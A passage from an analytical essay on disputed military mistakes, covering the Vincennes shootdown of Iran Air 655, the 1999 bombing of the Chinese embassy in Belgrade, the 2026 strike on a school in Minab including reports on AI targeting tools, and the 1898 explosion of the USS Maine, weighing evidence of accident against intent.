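Navy medical specialists suggested that the descent reports were a case of "scenario fulfilment". Once the crew believed an F-14 was attacking, some may have unconsciously distorted what they saw to fit that belief. Fogarty also raised a simpler possibility, that someone read out the decreasing distance to the aircraft and others mistook it for altitude.

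In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding puts more of the blame on how the Navy and its contractor, RCA, developed Aegis. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of the technology, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and how fast, but his bosses refused. Operators therefore had to work this out during combat by comparing altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on scratch pads. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements and then discussed them with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours. By the time sailors could try the system, it was too late to change the basic design. Government auditors also found, from interviews conducted before the shootdown, that tests of the system were unrealistic because crews could guess where the threats would come from.

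Ding also discusses a theory about track numbers. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as 4474, but the system then switched to 4131, the number that the *Sides* had given it, and reassigned 4474 to a distant American naval aircraft. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have seen that aircraft's altitude and speed instead of the airliner's. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but someone could still have looked up 4474. His timeline shows one operator doing so for five seconds, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. That is suspiciously close to the 445 knots that the ship later reported. However, a different man made most of the descent reports.

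Jaffe told his story long after the disaster, but a very similar recommendation from 1988 supports it. After seeing a mock-up of the system, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy examine ways of showing on the large displays whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci expected changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

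Some writers use the case as a warning about trusting computers too much. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) attributes the shootdown largely to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusions, and says that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as a fighter. Fogarty's account, however, attributes the label to people rather than to Aegis. The air-warfare officer who advised Rogers accepted his colleagues' reports that the airliner was descending without checking his own console, which would have shown it climbing. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis.

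A correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last mistaken report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because a climbing aircraft could also have attacked. He argued that Rogers had to treat any possibly hostile aircraft as he would an F-14. That argument gives too little weight to the chance that the aircraft was carrying passengers. A captain should require a higher probability of attack before firing when passengers may be aboard.

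### Why Iran rejected the explanation

Iran's *Memorial* (1990) to the Court calls the shootdown an international crime. It alleges that the Americans knew the aircraft was an airliner and, separately, that the *Vincennes* was seeking a fight.

For the first charge, Iran relied heavily on the ship's advanced sensors. It argued that a dozen people could not all have misread such simple consoles, and that the crew had recognised an Iranian patrol plane that morning without a transponder signal. Reagan had reasoned similarly in 1983, saying that no pilot could mistake a Boeing 747 for anything else. But Crowe had already pointed out in 1988 that people still had to identify the type of aircraft when using Aegis, and Fogarty had found that the ship's radar operators could not tell an aircraft's size. The patrol plane was on a routine flight that the ship was already monitoring, so the crew may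 have recognised it by its behaviour. The mistake also did not require a dozen people to misread their consoles, because Rogers was listening to a few advisers who repeated each other's mistakes.

Iran's better argument came from the ship's own radio warnings, which gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, so somebody on the *Vincennes* knew it was climbing. But Fogarty found that Rogers also received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, and that the false reports began only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. The warnings suggest that the crew was careless, but they do not show that Rogers disbelieved the false reports.

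Early American statements made the accident claim harder to believe. Crowe said at first that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Iran called these statements a campaign of misinformation. The *Vincennes* crew had reported the same speed and dive, so Crowe was probably repeating their errors. But analysts sent preliminary results from the recordings on 8 and 9 July, and the memorial quotes a magazine of 16 July in which the Pentagon still insisted that the aircraft had transmitted a military transponder code. The findings may not have reached the Pentagon's spokesmen, but Iran had some reason to suspect something worse than error.

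The ship's position also counted against the Americans. The *Vincennes* had told the airliner that the ship was in international waters, but Iran said it was inside Iranian territorial waters, and Ding agrees. The Americans said in their defence that the gunboats had fired first and then approached the ships. Crowe held Iran principally responsible because it had let an airliner take off into a gunfight. In reply, Iran quoted the captain of the *Sides*, Commander Carlson, who wrote in 1989 that the helicopter had been too close to the gunboats and that the *Vincennes* had pressed for permission to fire. He also wrote that the cruiser was nicknamed "Robo Cruiser". His account supports the charge of aggression, but a captain eager to fight can still sincerely mistake an airliner for a fighter jet.

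Nobody on the *Vincennes* was punished. Crist gave the air-warfare officer a letter of censure, but on Crowe's advice Carlucci ordered it withdrawn. In 1990 the Navy awarded medals to two of the ship's senior officers, including Rogers. Navy officials, quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, said the medals recognised the officers' whole tour on the ship. That may well be true, but Iranians could easily see the medals as a reward for the shootdown.

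The United States also never formally apologised. Reagan sent Iran a note expressing deep regret, according to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. His government held that the ship had acted in self-defence, and a White House statement in the Reagan Library described the deaths as "ultimately the result of the conflict between Iran and Iraq". A formal apology would have been awkward for a government that had just cleared the ship's crew and blamed Iran.

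Iran's second charge is much stronger than its first. There is good evidence that the *Vincennes* was aggressive and that its crew handled information badly, but no good evidence that Rogers or his advisers knew they were firing at an airliner. Iran also argues in its memorial that the regional headquarters must have known, because American intelligence could hear the airliner's open radio calls. But Fogarty had found in 1988 that headquarters had no usable live data from the ship and could not check the ship's report in time. Headquarters approved an attack, after a warning, on an aircraft reported to be an F-14.

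### The ceasefire with Iraq

About two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution that it had resisted for a year. One explanation is that its leaders took the attack as a sign that the United States was entering the war on Iraq's side, and decided they could not fight both countries.

The timing fits, and so does a later Iranian pleading published by the International Court of Justice, which describes American actions up to and including 3 July as part of a "deliberate policy" to help Iraq. But Iran's lawyers wrote this years afterwards, for a case in which Iran benefited from portraying the United States as hostile, so it is weak evidence of what Iran's leaders were thinking in July 1988.

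Iran's leaders had other reasons to fear American intervention. The US Navy had attacked Iranian warships in April and was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. An Iranian leader who believed the shootdown was an accident could still have concluded that the United States had joined the war.

Iraq's recent victories also put pressure on Iran. Fogarty's background section describes Iraqi successes on the ground and renewed air attacks on Iranian oil facilities and tankers in the weeks before the shootdown. The loss of the airliner may have hastened Iran's decision to stop fighting, but its military position was a strong reason to do so anyway. If the shootdown was decisive, it is an unusual case in which mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack helped to end a war.

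### The court case and the settlement

Iran first took its complaint to ICAO, whose governing council did not condemn the United States. In May 1989 Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States objected that the Court had no jurisdiction, and the judges were due to hear the objection in September 1994. Shortly before the hearing, the two governments asked for a postponement so that they could negotiate, according to the Court's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*. They settled in February 1996, so the Court never ruled on what the Vincennes crew knew.

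The International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* records that the United States had called the incident a "terrible human tragedy" and expressed "deep regret". The agreement also specifies that it is not a legal precedent. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims. Briscoe, in *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*, reported that families would receive $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. The United States had earlier offered $50,000 less in each category, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers Up to $250,000 for Each Death on Iran Jet* (1989).

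The two governments described the settlement differently. The State Department said no American money would go to the Iranian government, and that the other $70 million settled banking claims and would go into accounts to pay American claimants and Iran's tribunal expenses. Tehran announced the whole settlement as a payment to Iran, and its state news agency, IRNA, said $30 million was for the lost aircraft. The American account of the $61.8 million is consistent with the reported rates, which produce exactly that sum if 164 of the 248 victims were wage earners. The annex on how to distribute the money apparently never became public, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016).

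The agreement settled all the legal claims, but Iranian officials did not adopt the American view that the shootdown was an accident. In 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner and said they had mistaken it for a missile, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran to pay families of victims of Ukraine plane crash $150,000 each* (2020), but Iranian officials did not change their view of Flight 655. On the anniversary in July 2026, a few months after an apparent American strike on a school in Minab, foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baqaei called the downing of Flight 655 one of the gravest crimes ever committed against the Iranian nation, according to IRNA's *US crime against Flight 655 will never be forgotten* (2026).

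## Strikes on wrong targets: the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the Minab school

Iran argued that a cruiser with such advanced sensors could not have mistaken an airliner for a fighter. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, many Chinese people likewise thought that a force with such good satellites and weapons must have hit it deliberately. Some people have made the same argument about the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

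The embassy bombing took place during NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo. Around midnight on 7 May, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the building, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 other people. The US government said it had meant to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency involved in buying military equipment.

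### How the CIA located the wrong building

Two American officials gave nearly identical accounts of the error. Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, explained it to the Chinese government in June (*Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering*, 1999), and CIA director George Tenet explained it to a House committee in July (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

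The CIA had a street address for the directorate, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the bombs needed coordinates, and none of the three maps officers consulted showed the building. An intelligence officer therefore estimated its position. According to Pickering, the officer started from two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east, whose addresses the CIA knew. The officer drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that its buildings had the same numbers as those on the parallel streets. That assumption was wrong, and the estimated position was that of the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate. Soldiers use this technique in the field to get a rough position, but it is far too imprecise for aiming bombs.

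The CIA reviewed the target at three meetings, but Tenet said that nobody questioned how the officer had found it. The proposal sent to the military did not mention that the location was an estimate, so reviewers there assumed it was accurate. The CIA had little practice at selecting targets. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a report for Congress, notes that this was the only one the agency selected in the campaign.

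### Why the databases did not catch the error

The military checked its targets against databases of embassies, hospitals and other places it was not supposed to hit. All the databases still listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles from the new building. American diplomats had visited the new building, and its address was in the phone book. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the right address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Tenet explained that the databases existed mainly to catalogue targets, and that keeping them up to date was unrewarding work that managers often cut first.

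Another check, by reviewers at the military's European Command, was circular. They compared the proposal's coordinates with those that mapping analysts had put into a database, so they could not discover that the original location was wrong. Satellite images did not help either, because they showed no flags or seals on the building.

One intelligence officer nearly stopped the strike. Targeting was not his job, but he heard about the proposal by chance and remembered that the directorate was a block away from the chosen building. On 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples responsible for the target. That evening he found information that supported his doubts, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list. By the time he reached someone in Naples, the bomber was already on its way. He never suspected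 that the building was an embassy, and the officers in Europe said they thought he meant that it might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate.

By these accounts, everyone involved still thought they were discussing a Yugoslav building, although an ignored warning can look like a sign of intent. The House committee interviewed the officer and the people he had called, and its chairman, Porter Goss, judged that they had simply misunderstood each other.

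Tenet had also complained about the databases before they failed, so he did not invent the problem afterwards as an excuse. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reported that he had listed the databases among his main concerns in a secret document in March 1999.

### Why China rejected the explanation

About ten hours after the bombing, China told the Security Council that NATO had "flagrantly attacked" its embassy, according to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest over Attack* (1999). Pickering's presentation did not change China's position. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) lists five objections. The ministry argued that the United States must have known where the embassy was, and that it knew the layout of foreign missions in Belgrade. It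 said that locating a bombing target with a method meant for soldiers in the field made no sense, and that American databases were updated often and kept targets apart from protected sites. It also found it inconceivable that the reviews had missed the error.

The first two objections treat the United States as a single actor. Some American officials did know the address, but the people who chose the target did not ask them. This case fits well with Jervis's hypothesis that governments see rivals as more coordinated than they are. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, admitted in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia* (1999) that he found the lapse embarrassing.

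The last objection is stronger. When Washington reported the results of its disciplinary review in April 2000, China replied that it was hard to believe that several people had neglected their duties and every level of review had failed (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results*, 2000). How plausible this is depends on how independent the reviews were. If three independent reviews each miss an error 10% of the time, all three will miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if all three rely on the same database, they will all miss the error whenever the database is wrong. In 1999 the embassy's old address had been copied from one database to another, so several failures had the same cause.

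Pickering undercut this defence when he argued against a conspiracy. He said the errors had occurred in "three separate and independent areas", so no group of plotters could have arranged them. But independent errors are also less likely to coincide by accident. His better argument was that some of the database errors dated from 1997, before anyone could have planned the strike.

Some Chinese observers had made up their minds before Pickering arrived. The South China Morning Post's *Bombing account 'will not be truth'* quotes Zhang Zhongyun, a professor at the Communist Party's training school, who thought no American explanation could satisfy China, because a government that had bombed the embassy on purpose would keep that secret and find an excuse. Zhang was right that a bare denial is weak evidence, since a guilty government would issue one too. But Pickering also gave details that China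 could check for itself, such as the street numbering and the maps.

### What Beijing students believed

*An Angle on Nationalism in China Today* reports a survey that the sociologist Dingxin Zhao conducted in the summer of 1999 among 1,211 students at three elite Beijing universities. About 75% thought the American government had bombed the embassy deliberately, and only 3.8% agreed that it was a technical error. The 3.8% figure may understate how many thought the bombing was an accident, because students who blamed careless officials might not have called it a technical error.

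Chinese media coverage explained only part of this. Students who followed it more closely were somewhat more likely to believe the strike was deliberate, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2), and most students had also used some Western media. In Zhao's 62 interviews, even many pro-American students did not believe the strike was an accident, mainly because they had faith in American military technology. Since five missiles had hit the embassy, they concluded the Americans must have been aiming at it.

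They were right about that, because the bombs hit the building they were aimed at. Some of their other reasoning rested on false information. One student said that American missiles found their targets by matching photographs, so somebody must have loaded a picture of the embassy. The bombs actually used satellite navigation to fly to a set of coordinates, regardless of what stood there.

The students had a better argument against the first American explanation, which was that the map was outdated. They pointed out that the embassy's site had been open land four years earlier, so nobody using a map that old would have chosen it as a target. Pickering resolved this objection in his fuller account, where he explained that the 1997 American map did show a building there but did not identify it. He conceded that early American statements had been "confused and contradictory", and many students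 had probably formed their opinion before he spoke.

### Reports of a deliberate strike

The most detailed case that NATO meant to hit the embassy came from two European newspapers, Britain's *Observer* and Denmark's *Politiken*. In *Nato bombed Chinese deliberately* (1999), Sweeney, Holsoe and Vulliamy reported that NATO had detected the embassy relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army and had removed it from the list of prohibited targets. They cited senior military and intelligence sources, as well as three NATO officers in Naples, Macedonia and Brussels. In November the *Observer* called the attack's accuracy a "deadly signal" to the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic (quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's *Fresh evidence that NATO's bombing of Chinese embassy in Belgrade was deliberate*, 1999).

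The British and American governments denied the story. According to Salon (2000), so did William Arkin, a former army intelligence officer who had studied the bombing sites. Arkin's view carries some weight because he had just severely criticised NATO's bombing campaign in a report for Human Rights Watch. A *New York Times* investigation in April 2000 also found no evidence that the bombing was deliberate, though its details left room for doubt, according to In These Times (2000). *New York Times on Chinese Embassy Bombing*, by the American media watchdog FAIR, defended the European reporters and said their sources included a four-star NATO general.

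These sources were anonymous, and their account is hard to reconcile with the official one. If the protected list still had the embassy at its old address, removing it from the list would not have exposed the new building. Publishing the list would settle that point. Without it, outsiders have to choose between the accounts of unnamed officers and those of officials with an interest in the answer.

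Hamre testified that, of more than 900 targets, this was the only one that planners had located in the wrong building, and that building was the embassy of a country that strongly opposed the war. This coincidence is the best circumstantial evidence for a deliberate strike, and it should make an observer more suspicious. But hitting the Russian embassy or a hospital would have seemed just as suspicious, so some such coincidence was more likely than this particular one.

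The United States also had little reason to bomb the embassy deliberately. As Pickering pointed out, it expected to need China's support in the Security Council to end the war. Knocking out a radio relay would have been a small gain in comparison. An accident is much more likely, although most of the detailed evidence for it comes from the government that dropped the bombs.

### Protests, payments and punishment

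The Chinese state press called the bombing punishment for China's opposition to NATO's campaign. Tens of thousands of people protested at the missions of the United States and other NATO countries in Beijing and five other cities. They threw rocks, set fire to the American consul-general's residence in Chengdu and trapped the American ambassador in his embassy for several days. Dumbaugh reports that China did not publicise any of the American apologies until 11 May and that President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from President Bill Clinton until 14 May. China also suspended talks with the United States on military contacts, arms control and human rights.

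The United States paid $4.5 million to those injured in the embassy bombing and to the families of the dead, and called the payment voluntary to avoid admitting legal liability. In December 1999 it also agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy building, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage that protesters had done to American missions.

China had also demanded severe punishment of those responsible. In April 2000 the CIA fired one mid-level employee and disciplined six others, according to *CIA-Embassy* (Swan 2000), though China put the total at eight. China was still demanding that Washington bring the perpetrators to justice, even though Dumbaugh writes that the property settlement presumed an end to such demands. One firing might be a reasonable penalty for a careless mistake, but anyone who believed the United States had attacked the embassy deliberately would think it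 far too lenient.

### The school in Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on the first morning of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The death toll is disputed. Al Jazeera (2026) reported on 3 March that Iranian authorities had counted 165 dead, mostly girls aged 7 to 12. Iranian state media later reported 182 dead, of whom 168 were children and 14 were teachers. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, found that in July there was still no complete list of the dead.

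President Donald Trump initially blamed Iran. "They have no accuracy whatsoever," he said on 7 March, as quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). He took the inaccuracy of Iran's weapons as evidence that Iran had fired, reversing the Belgrade argument that American weapons were too accurate for the strike to have been an accident. A video released by an Iranian news agency then showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school, while smoke was already rising from the school. Only the United States was using Tomahawks in the war.

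A preliminary American investigation concluded that the United States had hit the school by mistake, according to officials who spoke anonymously to The Intercept. The building had once been part of the Iranian Revolutionary Guards base, and the military had used coordinates based on long-outdated information. The Jerusalem Post (2026), summarising a *New York Times* report, adds that Defense Intelligence Agency data still labelled the school a military target. Iran had fenced it off from the base by 2016.

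In July, three sources told CNN that the target-preparation software contained alerts to re-check old intelligence, and that senior officials had ignored them for "expediency". One source said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the school, but that the information never reached the target database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these claims. If they are accurate, the military had more warning than the Belgrade planners did.

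The American government has been much less open about the Minab strike than it was in 1999, when Pickering took a detailed explanation to Beijing within six weeks. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base. The New Arab's *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion* reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, called this claim a "baseless fabrication" and the strike a war crime. Trump said in late June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was responsible. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In September, *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), by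 Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, cited officials involved in the investigation, but this was not an official publication. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

### The clinic that the missiles missed

Al Jazeera made the most careful argument that the strike might have been deliberate. Its reporters used satellite images to show that the original military compound had split into three parts: the base, a school that had its own walls and gates by 2016, and a clinic that opened in January 2025. The missiles hit the base and the school but not the clinic. Al Jazeera asked how planners whose intelligence was good enough to spare a new clinic could have missed a school that had been separate for about ten years. The headline called the strike likely "deliberate", but the article left open whether it was deliberate or caused by an outdated database.

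Old data could easily explain why the missiles hit the school and missed the clinic. A target list based on images from 2013 would have included the building that became the school, because it was then inside the base. It would probably not have included the clinic, which had not been built yet. The argument that the strike was deliberate would be stronger if the clinic had replaced an older military building on the same spot, or if the missiles had hit nearly everything else in the compound.

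The images are much better evidence that the military could have known about the school. Al Jazeera found them on Google Earth, and by 2018 they showed a children's sports field and brightly painted walls.

### What is known about the role of AI

Whether AI contributed to the strike remains unknown, but American forces were using it in the war. According to Newsweek, Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

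Reports conflict on whether AI was responsible. According to The Jerusalem Post, officials in March were looking into whether AI or another intelligence system had caused the mistake and thought it unlikely. By November, according to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed over-reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

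None of these reports establishes whether an AI tool proposed the school as a target, or whether anyone relied on such a tool instead of checking the building. If the database already listed the school as a military building, an AI tool that used the database would probably have repeated the error without having caused it. Crootof argues that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and more widely, but that the main fault lies with how the Pentagon selects its targets. The embassy bombing shows that people can make this kind of mistake without AI.

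### When competence is evidence of intent

An accurate strike is good evidence that the bombs did not go astray, but that is only one kind of accident. Suppose an observer who hears only that bombs have hit an embassy gives a 60% chance that they went astray, 30% that planners had the wrong building, and 10% that they meant to hit the embassy. The observer then learns that all the bombs hit the embassy and nothing else nearby. This practically rules out stray bombs but is equally likely under the other two explanations, so the chance of a deliberate strike rises from 10% to 25%, and the chance that planners had the wrong building rises from 30% to 75%. The Beijing students had reason to become more suspicious, but they could not tell from the bombs' accuracy whether the strike was deliberate or planners had the wrong building.

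A military's ability to aim precisely is weak evidence that it keeps good records. Crootof cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, where American forces also had precise weapons.

Even a very reliable process will sometimes fail if a military uses it often enough. If planners identify the wrong building for one target in 900 on average, they have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a campaign of 900 targets. At that rate, a force that strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours should expect about one such mistake. One wrong target in a long campaign is therefore weak evidence of intent, though a series of strikes on similar protected sites would be much stronger evidence.

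A military's competence is stronger evidence that a strike was deliberate when the people who chose the target clearly had the right information. If records showed that the Belgrade planners had seen the embassy's new address, or that officers approving the Minab strike had seen recent images of the school, it would be much harder to believe that they did not know what they were hitting. Telling a military about a protected site does not quite prove that the people who chose the target knew about it, because the information may never have reached them. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after Doctors Without Borders had given its coordinates to all sides.

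When a military strikes the wrong building, its capability is usually better evidence of carelessness than of intent, because a force that can easily check a building has less excuse for not doing so. In the House hearing on Belgrade, Representative Julian Dixon distinguished a pilot's split-second error under fire from a mistake made over weeks of planning, and said the second "demands that we do better". If officials in 2026 did ignore alerts about old data to save time, they took a serious risk with civilian lives, even if none of them knew the building was a school.

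## Ships and submarines lost to unknown causes

There was little doubt about whose weapons hit the buildings in Belgrade and Minab, but when a warship blows up or a submarine disappears, people may argue for decades about whether anyone attacked it. The wreckage is under water, many of the witnesses are dead, and a navy that lost the vessel through its own carelessness has reasons to blame an enemy.

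### The explosion in Havana harbour

The American battleship *Maine* reached Havana on 25 January 1898 to protect American interests in Cuba, where rebels were fighting for independence from Spain. At 9:40 p.m. on 15 February, its forward magazines, which stored gunpowder and shells, exploded and destroyed the front third of the ship. Admiral Rickover's *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed* (1976), the best-known study of the disaster, counts 266 dead out of 354 men.

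The *Maine*'s captain, Charles Sigsbee, thought he was under attack, and his first order on deck was to post sentries to repel boarders. Yet within hours he asked Washington to have the public withhold judgment until he could report further, according to *Remember the "MAINE"* (Jons, 2005). Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, blamed Spanish "dirty treachery". But Philip Alger, the Navy's leading expert on explosives, told a Washington newspaper within days that the damage seemed to come from a magazine explosion. The *New York Times* also argued early on that a coal fire was the cause, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Introductory Essay*.

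Investigators agree that the magazines exploded. They disagree about what set them off.

| Investigation | How it examined the wreck | What it blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish inquiry, 1898 | Divers in muddy water | Fire in a coal bunker |
| American court of inquiry, 1898 | Divers in muddy water | Mine under the front of the ship |
| US Navy board, 1911 | The wreck itself, after engineers pumped the water away | Mine about 45 feet further back |
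| Rickover's engineers, 1976 | Photographs and records from 1911 | Internal explosion, probably from a coal fire |
| *National Geographic*, 1998 | Computer models | Undecided, leaning towards a mine |

### The bent keel and the folded plate

The Spanish investigators had an obvious interest in finding that the Maine's explosion was an accident. Spain's minister for the colonies had told the governor of Cuba to gather every fact that could clear Spain. But their reasoning was sensible. They found no cables for setting off a mine electrically, and the water was so calm that the ship was unlikely to have struck a mine. Nobody had reported a column of water or dead fish, which they would have expected after an underwater explosion. Cox (2018) notes in *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!* that the American press ignored their conclusion.

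The American Naval Court of Inquiry relied mainly on the keel, the steel spine along the bottom of the ship. Near the bow, at frame 18 (one of the ship's ribs), the keel had broken and bent into an upside-down V, about 30 feet above its normal position. The court decided that only a mine could have done this. It also cited two distinct explosions, the first sharp like a gunshot, and found that the front of the ship had risen markedly at the first. It could not determine who had laid the mine.

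The court's three members were seagoing officers who made little use of technical experts. They left no record of how they reached their verdict from conflicting testimony. They noted that coal had never caught fire spontaneously on the *Maine*, but Fisher (2009) points out in *Destruction of the Maine (1898)* that they did not mention that it had on other American ships. A naval board had reported that bunker fires on the *New York* and the *Cincinnati* charred woodwork in adjacent magazines. The board wanted a double wall between coal and ammunition, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Analysis of the Destruction of the U.S.S. Maine*.

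In 1911 army engineers built a watertight wall around the wreck and pumped out the water so a second Navy board could examine the keel. The board decided that gases from the exploding magazines could have bent it, which removed the court's main evidence for a mine. But further back, under the magazine that held reserve ammunition for the 6-inch guns, the board found about 100 square feet of bottom plating folded inwards. It concluded that a mine had exploded there instead.

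The board kept its conclusion after losing the original evidence for it. That can be reasonable if the new evidence is better, but the board never explained why the folded plate was better. Rickover could not follow its reasoning and speculated that its members were unwilling, only 13 years after the war, to ask whether there had been a mine at all.

Rickover recruited two specialists in explosions and ship damage, Ib Hansen and Robert Price, to study the 1911 photographs. They saw none of the tearing and distortion that a mine should have caused. In their reconstruction, the magazines blew out the sides and decks, leaving the bow attached to the rest of the ship by little more than the keel. The bow then rolled over while the rest flooded, and these movements bent the keel upwards. The plate could have folded in the blast or when water rushed in afterwards.

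They thought the most likely trigger was a coal fire in bunker A-16, beside the reserve magazine. Freshly broken coal reacts with air and gives off heat. If the heat cannot escape, the reaction speeds up until the coal burns. Such fires often smouldered deep in the pile without setting off the alarm. Nobody had inspected the bunker for nearly 12 hours.

For the centenary, *National Geographic* hired Advanced Marine Enterprises to model both explanations, and Fisher summarises the results. Within four hours, a coal fire could have heated the nearest gunpowder, four inches away behind a steel plate, enough to ignite it. A keg mine holding 100 pounds of black powder could also have sunk the ship, but only if perfectly placed. The company leaned towards a mine because it expected an internal explosion to blow the folded plate outwards, and a mine better explained a hollow in the harbour floor.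 Some of its own analysts disagreed, as did experts who had worked with Rickover.

Jons, a naval engineer, has a good answer to the argument about the plate. He says it probably did go outwards first. Photographs of its underside show that it had come cleanly away from its supports, and its edges had torn as if it had been stretched in every direction, like the skin of a balloon. Pressure from inside the ship would do that, whereas a mine would have crushed the plate into its supports. When the gas from the explosion collapsed, water surged back and folded the loose plate inwards. Jons calculates that a current of five feet per second would have been enough. Water at that speed presses on a plate of this size with more than a ton of force.

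The plate's condition is another problem for the mine theory. If a mine had pushed the plate inwards before the magazine exploded, the plate would have been very close to that larger explosion, which wrecked much stronger parts of the ship. It should not have survived as a fairly smooth sheet.

### How settled the question is

The explosion that sank the USS *Maine* almost certainly began inside the ship. Fahey (2023), in *Why did the USS Maine explode?*, adds that no credible evidence of a plot has appeared in 125 years, and that laying a mine under a guarded battleship would have been very difficult. People have still proposed many culprits. Macmillan's *Did Terrorists Sink the Maine?* describes a 1995 book that blamed fanatical followers of Valeriano Weyler, a former Spanish governor of Cuba. An inscription added to the *Maine* monument in Havana after the Cuban revolution blames American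 imperialism.

The coal fire is much less certain. McSherry objects in *How Likely was a Coal Bunker Fire Aboard the Battleship MAINE?* that no witness or physical evidence shows there was a fire. Cox adds that officers on both American inquiries had dealt with bunker fires and still rejected the explanation, and that the *Maine*'s coal may have been less prone to ignite than most coal of its type. Fahey accepts that there is no direct proof but thinks a fire best explains the evidence. Unstable ammunition is another possibility, though no specific evidence supports it.

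*Remember the Maine!*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay reissued in 2026, calls the cause of the USS *Maine*'s sinking contested. That is fair if "cause" means the spark that set off the magazine. Otherwise it overstates the case for a mine, because the 1998 models showed only that a well-placed mine could have sunk the ship, and the photographs are evidence against one.

### How far the explosion caused the war

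The United States and Spain were already close to a confrontation over Cuba. Spain's commander there, Valeriano Weyler, had forced Cuban civilians into badly run camps to separate them from the rebels, and American newspapers reported their suffering at length. The American government warned Spain in the summer of 1897 that the fighting had to end, and President William McKinley repeated the warning in December. Spain recalled Weyler and offered the Cubans self-government within its empire, but the rebels wanted independence and refused. Silbey (2017), in *A Match is Nothing Without a Fuse*, thinks the United States and Spain might well have avoided war if the rebels had accepted.

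The explosion made a compromise harder. Two days later, William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* announced that an "infernal machine" had split the ship in two and printed a drawing of a mine wired to a Spanish fort. Hearst also offered $50,000 for the conviction of the criminals. Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World* also blamed a bomb or a mine, although Pulitzer privately said that nobody outside a lunatic asylum believed Spain had approved it. Silbey doubts that the newspapers created the desire for war and thinks they gave readers a message they already agreed with. Even so, the newspapers could have made readers surer of what they were inclined to believe.

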